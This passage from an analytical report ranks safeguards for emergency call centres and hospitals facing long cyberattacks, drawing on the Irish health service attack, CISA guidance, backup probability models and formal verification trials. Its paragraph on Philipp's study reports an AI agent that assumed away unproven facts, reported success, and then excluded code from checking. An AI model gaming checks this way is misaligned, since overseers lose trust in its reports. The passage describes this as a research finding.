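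A hospital is easier to disconnect in one respect, because patients arrive in person, but it has far more internal links. Laboratory machines and scanners may stop working when they can't reach the server that checks their software licences. Unplugging them for a test would reveal this fault too.

### The minimum service

The agencies let each operator decide how much service is enough. For a call centre, a reasonable minimum would be to answer every voice call, record an address and a callback number, and send a crew by radio. It should also keep accepting texts if it normally does, since some deaf callers have no other way to reach it. Pictures, video, online crime reports and statistics can wait.

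The minimum also needs to be stated as a number. Working on paper, the centre in the busy-evening example needs ten call-takers instead of five to block no more than one caller in a hundred. If the busy period lasts eight hours a day, the five extra positions take 280 staff hours a week, or about seven more full-time people. A small centre could manage that for a weekend with overtime, but for three months it would have to borrow staff. The HSE identified burnout as a risk within days of the attack and had to introduce rotas for recovery staff.

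The Irish guidance is a good starting point for a hospital. The HSE told providers to limit themselves to emergency, urgent and time-critical care. That covers the emergency department, intensive care, births and urgent surgery, along with the blood supplies, tests and scans they need. Routine clinics, planned operations and billing can stop.

Some Irish hospitals couldn't safely continue radiotherapy because they had lost access to patients' treatment plans, and a few used private clinics to take new scans. One hospital couldn't tell who had an appointment unless patients brought their letters. To keep time-critical care running, a hospital needs offline copies of treatment plans and the appointment list, as well as the medicine lists for its downtime procedures.

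Suppose a hospital laboratory handles 2,000 samples a day, and each one takes six minutes of staff time to check, label and report using paper forms. That is 200 staff hours, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. If the hospital sends only the most urgent fifth, five people are enough. Doctors should agree in advance which tests count as urgent, because otherwise the laboratory will get all 2,000 forms and the urgent ones will wait with the rest.

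Long isolation also delays patches. The Australian-led advice lists this as a risk, along with infection from memory sticks, which staff use more when the network is down. The hospital in the earlier queue example had 40 new flaws to fix each month and could fix 50. If it fixed none during three months of isolation, 120 would be waiting, and clearing them at the spare rate of ten a month would take a year. It should therefore fix the most dangerous flaws before it reconnects and leave the least exposed machines disconnected for longer.

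### Cost, unknown connections and old advice

The most practical objection is cost. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, argues in CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) that the plan needs a lot of equipment on standby and that many companies won't pay for it. James Winebrenner, whose company Elisity sells network security, also says operators lack money.

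In 2021 the HSE's computing budget was about €202 million, or 0.9% of its total budget, and PwC expected the repairs to cost a multiple of that amount. Isolating only the minimum service is much cheaper than duplicating everything, and the Australian-led group notes that each step brings some benefit even if the operator never finishes. Much of a call centre's standby equipment is radios, cards and a whiteboard. A rural hospital has a harder choice, because separating each scanner and analyser takes money from patient care.

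CISA offers free assessments, but these are still at the pilot stage. Its regional offices, which will do much of the work, have lost many staff, although Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency has approval to hire 329 people. The guidance is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that regulators, insurers and courts may ask after an attack why an organisation ignored it.

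Winebrenner also objects that operators can't plan to work without outside companies until they can list them, which most can't do. Ireland's experience supports this, because the HSE had to compile its list during a crisis. CISA answers that mapping connections is part of the preparation and that its assessments can help. That is a fair reply for a call centre, which has perhaps a few dozen connections and can find most of them by inspecting the equipment room and then unplugging things in a test. A large hospital will probably never have a complete map, but it can start with one service, such as the emergency laboratory, and trace everything that service needs.

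Forno also thinks that CI Fortify looks like traditional continuity planning, disaster recovery and incident response, which organisations should have adopted long ago. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, says in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that most security advice is about keeping intruders out, while CI Fortify is about what to do once that has failed. Forno is right that the individual parts are old, but most existing plans don't allow for such a long outage or for the loss of outside help. The HSE had plans for storms, pandemics and terrorist attacks, but all of them assumed that its computers would keep working. Its maternity hospitals had a plan for losing their electronic records, but only for a short time, such as during an upgrade.

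## Which safeguards still work when flaws are cheap to find

The Irish health service assumed in its plans that its computers would keep working. Many safeguards depend on a less obvious assumption, that attackers find software flaws slowly and at great expense. A safeguard depends on this assumption if it becomes cheaper to defeat when flaws become cheaper to find. For example, an attacker needs a new flaw to get through a fully patched firewall, and AI makes new flaws cheaper to find. To stop a dispatcher from writing an address on a card, an attacker would have to cut a phone line, jam a radio or get into the room, and a better tool for finding flaws would help little with these.

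### Friction and hard barriers

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its account of Mythos Preview, the model that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Some defences work mostly by making an attack so tedious that few people bother. Anthropic expects these to become considerably weaker, because an AI model can get through tedious steps quickly. It expects hard barriers, which block a step outright, to keep their value.

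Over several thousand scans, the AI model Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system, that a remote attacker could trigger, but the system's layered defences stopped it from turning any of them into a remote break-in. Those defences protect much less against attackers who already have an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, the model defeated them by combining two, three or four flaws. On another operating system, FreeBSD, it took complete control of a server over the internet through a 17-year-old flaw, because the usual defences happened not to cover that code.

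For a call centre, this means that a second login on the dispatch computer is no substitute for a separate machine for web searches.

The distinction between friction and hard barriers is less clear than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic counts placing the operating system's code at random positions in memory as a hard barrier, yet its own model got past this by using an extra flaw to read the positions. A software barrier holds only until someone finds another flaw, so the most valuable barriers for a call centre are physical ones, such as having no cable between two systems.

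A little-known backup product is no longer safe just because few people have heard of it. Obscurity protected software mostly by making attacks harder or less profitable, and AI weakens that protection. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that analysing a program and building an exploit costs about the same however many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If an exploit costs $200,000 and 100 call centres run the program, the attacker has to earn $2,000 from each centre to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the attacker needs only $20 from each. Keeping source code secret also protects less than it did, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can rebuild plausible source code from a compiled program and then search it for flaws.

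### How the safeguards did in practice

The table applies the same question to the safeguards in the incidents described so far.

| Safeguard | What an attacker must do | Cheaper with AI? | Held | Failed or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patches | Use a flaw before staff install the repair | Yes | No clear case | Irish hospitals, 2021 |
| Detection software | Avoid notice, or finish before anyone responds | Partly | Ireland's Department of Health, 2021 | Irish health service, 2021; CrowdStrike, 2024 |
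| Second route or copy of the same kind | Break both with one exploit or one cut | Yes, for software | Nebraska, 2023, for about 30 hours | Oakland, 2026; Nebraska, 2024 |
| Network separation | Find a path across, or trick someone into making one | Partly | Ireland's vaccination system, 2021 | Suisun City's dispatch room, 2026; Irish hospitals, 2021 |
| Service on a different system | Attack two systems | Yes, but twice the work | Vermont's phone lines and police databases, 2026; Hays County, 2024 | Vermont's dispatch software, 2026 |
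| Help from neighbours | Disable or overload them too | Yes, if they share software | Suisun City, 2026; North Carolina, 2024 | San Diego's hospitals, 2021, in part |
| Backup copies of data | Reach the copies, or spoil them early | Little, if offline | Bucks County, 2024 | Irish health service, 2021; CodeRED, 2025 |
| Test calls from outside | Recognise the test phones and let them through | Little | No clear case | Optus, 2025 |
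| Paper and radio | Block the phones or radio, or wait for staff to tire | Little | Bucks County, 2024; Vermont, 2026 | San Diego's hospitals, 2021, in part |

The safeguards that held, such as Vermont's police databases and Ireland's vaccination system, generally shared little with whatever had failed.

The table probably understates the value of prevention, because attacks stopped by a patch don't make the news. It also leaves out memory-safe languages, machine-checked proofs and one-way links, because none of these incidents tested them. The evidence on these methods comes from laboratories and aircraft.

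### What a backup is worth when exploits are common

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of having a working exploit for any given dispatch program, and AI raises that to 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that attackers use any exploit they have on every copy they can reach. The table shows the yearly chance that a centre loses both its main program and its fallback.

| Fallback | Exploits rare (1%) | Exploits common (50%) |
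|---|---|---|
| Identical program on the same network | 1% | 50% |
| Different program with independent flaws | 0.01% | 25% |
| Different program, with a tenth of the risk shared | 0.11% | 26% |
| Identical program, isolated | 0.1% | 5% |
| Paper, failing one time in 20 | 0.05% | 2.5% |

A backup that runs the same program as the main system adds no protection, because one exploit works on both. If the backup runs a different program, the attacker needs two exploits. When exploits are rare and the attacker has a 1% chance of having one for each program, the chance of having both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. When exploits are common and the chance for each program is 50%, the chance of having both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Compared with an identical backup, a different program used to cut the centre's risk by a factor of 100, and now cuts it only by half. It still prevents more losses than before,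 because it lowers the risk by 25 percentage points instead of about one.

Paper can also fail, for example because the night shift has never practised using it, but its chance of failing stays at one in 20 whether exploits are rare or common. The program and paper are more likely to both fail when exploits are common, but only because the program fails more often.

The isolated row assumes that an attacker who has an exploit can reach the isolated copy one time in ten. When exploits are rare, a different program is safer than an isolated copy of the same one, with a risk of 0.01% compared with 0.1%. When exploits are common, the isolated copy is safer, with a risk of 5% compared with 25%. If the chance of an exploit is *p* and the chance of reaching the isolated copy is *r*, the risk is *p*² with a different program and *pr* with an isolated copy, so isolation is the better choice once *p*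 exceeds *r*. A centre that can afford both has a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%, about the same as with paper.

These percentages are invented, and a real attacker doesn't hit every centre. But the reversal depends only on exploits becoming more common than ways to reach an isolated backup, which seems likely if staff keep the backup switched off and unplugged.

### Two programs with the same mistakes

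In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs have independent flaws, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

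Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates implied about 126 such cases by chance. Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities. People who work separately still find the same parts of a problem hard. Several programmers, for instance, overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

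AI-written programs often fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 AI models, each writing in three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Changing the language didn't remove the overlap. Of 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the wrong circle around three points.

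Ron and colleagues still found that having three programs vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for about 218 of the 387. But the gain didn't come only from that outlier, since 68% of the groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

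Both experiments used one small problem and random inputs, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not carry over to other programs. Neither experiment measured flaws that an attacker could exploit. They are good evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, but poor evidence about how much the flaws in two dispatch products overlap. Testing can't settle that question either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

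A buyer can still check for the more obvious overlaps by asking each supplier for a list of components. Two dispatch programs from different companies may run on the same operating system, store calls in the same database software and have the same security agent installed, as many of CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. Changing one shared component is cheaper than commissioning a new program.

Suppliers could also vary a program automatically, giving each customer's copy a different layout in memory so that an exploit tuned for one copy fails on the next. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) says this is rare because it needs scarce expertise and a design for one system seldom suits another, and suggests that AI agents could do the work. Varying the copies would slow an attack on a whole state at once, but would do little against a mistake in the program's logic, which every copy would still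 contain.

AI can also become a shared cause of failure. In *SoK*, a survey published in August 2026, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure. They warn that many operators may depend on the same AI model, data source or update channel, so one upstream compromise could affect them all. For example, dispatch products from two rival companies could fail together if both used the same model to sort calls. A fallback should therefore work without any AI service.

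Only 23 of the survey's sources deal with failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on what AI lets attackers and defenders do. The researchers say these counts reflect what people have written about, not how often such events happen. Their practical advice is easier to accept because it would be sensible even if such failures were rare. They recommend limiting AI tools' permissions in these settings, requiring human approval for risky actions, and keeping a manual fallback that staff have practised. They also propose judging detection by the time from the start of an incident to its containment, a measure on which Optus did badly despite its early alert.

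### Memory-safe languages

Some programming languages let a program write data past the end of the space reserved for it, overwriting whatever comes next. This mistake, called a buffer overrun, can let an attacker replace part of the program with their own instructions. Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress With Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) calls it a classic vulnerability, and the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw was a buffer overrun. Memory-safe languages check or forbid such writes, so attackers can't exploit the mistake.

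Programming languages that rule out buffer overruns still prevent them even when flaws become easy to find. An attacker has to look instead for a flaw in the language's own tools, in older components that the program still uses, or in the program's logic.

Logic flaws limit the benefit of removing memory mistakes. They are gaps between what a program does and what its designers meant, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. Automated tools used to be poor at finding them because they don't usually crash the program. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview finds them reliably, including login bypasses and flaws that let attackers delete data remotely. Suppose a product has a 50% yearly chance of an exploit, and the supplier removes all its memory mistakes, which make up half of its exploitable flaws. If exploits for different flaws turn up independently, the yearly chance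 falls to about 29%, because the chance of escaping one rises from 0.5 to the square root of 0.5. That is a useful reduction, but the emergency centre still needs a fallback.

Rewriting an old program is also expensive and can introduce new faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a proposal to have AI rewrite large bodies of code to make them more secure. A call centre can only ask its dispatch supplier for such a rewrite, and the supplier would need to run the old and new versions side by side on real calls for some time.

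### Formal verification and the helicopter test

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Testing can't offer that assurance. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) says of automated attackers that "not found" often only means "not reached", and that a different attacker may search elsewhere.

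The best-known trial is HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed their tools on a small open-source quadcopter, after which Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Professional testers tried to hack into the aircraft at the start and again later. According to *The HACMS program*, the researchers assumed that attackers had no physical access but knew everything about the design, including all the source code, which makes the trial unusually relevant here.

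At first, the testers could take over the systems remotely. On the quadcopter, they got in through the camera's Wi-Fi connection and replaced the ground control station with their own. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the engineers then separated the camera from the flight controls, so attackers could still interrupt the camera but not reach the controls. This separation relied on seL4, a small verified program that runs beneath the others and controls which of them can communicate.

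According to DARPA, the Little Bird flew its final test with two pilots on board while testers attacked it. The testers used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft. A call centre could use the same design to keep its phones working even when an attacker controls the screen that displays callers' pictures.

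The proofs covered only what the researchers specified. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the autopilot's guarantee protected the aircraft from malformed messages, but not from harmful commands in the correct format. Similarly, an intruder with a dispatcher's password could use valid commands to mark every crew at a call centre as busy, and the lock command at Optus was also valid.

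Verified software has been rare because writing the proofs by hand was expensive. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) shows that general coding agents can now write them. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs, some of which could crash the system. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each of the 6,657 lines of code. The two researchers designed its overall structure but didn't have to read it, because a proof checker verified it.

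Their main theorem limits which outputs the system may produce. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the only possible outputs are "hello world" and a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and note that anyone can run the system and see that it responds. The omission matters more for an emergency service, because a dispatch program that froze for ever would satisfy such a theorem. A supplier that offers a proof should also prove that every call reaches a screen or sets off an alarm within a stated time.

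*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), an account from a German security company, describes AI agents writing a collection of security programs and a proof tool checking 49,280 separate conditions. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. This is a single comparison, and for most of the collection the proofs show only that the code won't hit certain errors while running, such as reading outside its memory, not that it computes the right answer.

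In one program, the agent swapped two items in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the items, and the program connected to another computer, but the first encrypted message failed. In another, the agent couldn't complete some proofs, so it told the tool to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent later excluded pieces of code from checking instead. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports the same tendency to weaken what has to be proved and concludes that human experts must check the specification.

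The small component that keeps the phones separate from everything else is a much better first target for formal verification than a whole dispatch program, because few people could write down everything a dispatch program should do. Collins Aerospace reported a first integration of seL4, a formally verified kernel, into aircraft mission software in 2025, years after the Little Bird helicopter flew with it. A version of the component that a county could buy is therefore probably some way off.

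### Separate networks and one-way links

Separating networks forces an attacker to find a path as well as a flaw. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends putting hard-to-patch systems behind tightly controlled layers and giving each component only the access it needs. Some evidence suggests that this works against AI. Britain's AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*). Stronger models have appeared since, so this result is quickly becoming outdated.

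Firewalls are software, so they separate networks less reliably as flaws become easier to find. Two networks with no cable between them avoid this problem, but people tend to bridge the gap by carrying files across on memory sticks, as in the Little Bird test, or by plugging in a modem so that a supplier can log in from home. Staff have to look for such bridges regularly, following the isolation steps in the CI Fortify guidance.

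A one-way link, also called a data diode, suits systems that need to send information but not receive it. In the usual design, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other has only a sensor, so nothing can travel back. Even an attacker who found a new flaw would have to rewire the link by hand to get around this.

The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. If the link carries data out of the dispatch network, to a statistics server or a read-only map for managers, an outside intruder can't get in through it. If it carries data in, a malicious file can still infect the protected side, although the intruder can't see the result or steal anything back through the link. A hospital that sends its medicine lists to an isolated computer needs an inward link, so it should send them as plain text in a fixed layout and have the receiver reject everything else.

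A one-way link can't be used for a phone conversation or to download a patch, and the sender never learns whether a message arrived. The usual remedy is to number the messages and send each one several times. If one copy in 1,000 goes missing at random, all three copies of a message will be lost about once in a billion messages. Staff at the receiving end can tell from a gap in the numbers that something is wrong.

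### The limits of paper

Paper scores best on the test, but dispatchers using it still need phones and radios, which increasingly depend on software. If the phone system shares a network with the dispatch program, just as Oakland's fibre and copper were damaged at the same point, the one-in-20 figure is far too low.

Staff working on paper also get tired. Suppose a centre takes 480 calls on a busy day and writes down one address in 200 wrongly. If reading the address back to the caller catches nine mistakes in ten, a crew goes to the wrong place about once every four days. If tired staff make twice as many mistakes, this happens about every two days, or 22 times in an outage as long as Suisun City's. These error rates are guesses, and tired staff probably also skip some of the reading back. A centre should therefore use paper to get through a few days while it sets up something better, such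 as an isolated backup program or desks at a neighbouring centre.

### A ranking for a small centre

A centre with five positions to fill around the clock employs about 25 people and may have one part-time technician. For such a centre, a reasonable order of spending is:

1. Practise paper and radio dispatch on every shift. Eight hours a year for 25 people comes to 200 hours, about a tenth of one full-time job.
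2. Give callers another way in. This means a published ten-digit number on a different carrier, and a tested agreement with a neighbour that uses different software.
3. Arrange for someone outside the centre's network to run automatic test calls. It takes a few phones and an alarm, and a group of counties could share the cost.
4. Take dispatch off the city or county network, move web searches to another machine, and keep suppliers' remote logins off until someone needs them.
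5. Require a second login check, and patch the devices that face the internet first.
6. Keep offline copies of the software, its settings and each night's data.
7. Install a small second dispatch program from another supplier on isolated computers.
8. Use one-way links where information only needs to leave, and ask for memory-safe code and proofs of the most critical parts in the next contract.

The order depends mainly on whether a measure still works when flaws are easy to find. The first two measures protect callers after the dispatch software fails, whatever the cause, and the third reveals when calls aren't arriving. The incidents also support these three measures most directly, although the evidence for test calls is that Optus lacked them. The last items either cost more or depend on a supplier.

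Ranking patching fifth is the most debatable choice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI will at first expose organisations that have neglected the basics. In the worked example, if better patching cut the chance of an exploit from 50% to 25%, the risk of losing both the program and paper would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%. Halving paper's failure rate through practice would reduce that risk by the same amount. But patching would also halve the centre's outages, and a working program serves callers better than the best-run paper system. A centre whose technician has spare time should therefore do the fifth item alongside the first.

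The prices behind the ranking are rough estimates, since no study has compared these safeguards by cost and number of callers protected. There are few incidents to draw on, and the accounts often come from the affected organisations. The order would also change with a centre's circumstances. A centre whose dispatch program runs on a supplier's computers, like Vermont's, can't do much with the fourth item and should move the second program up to take its place.
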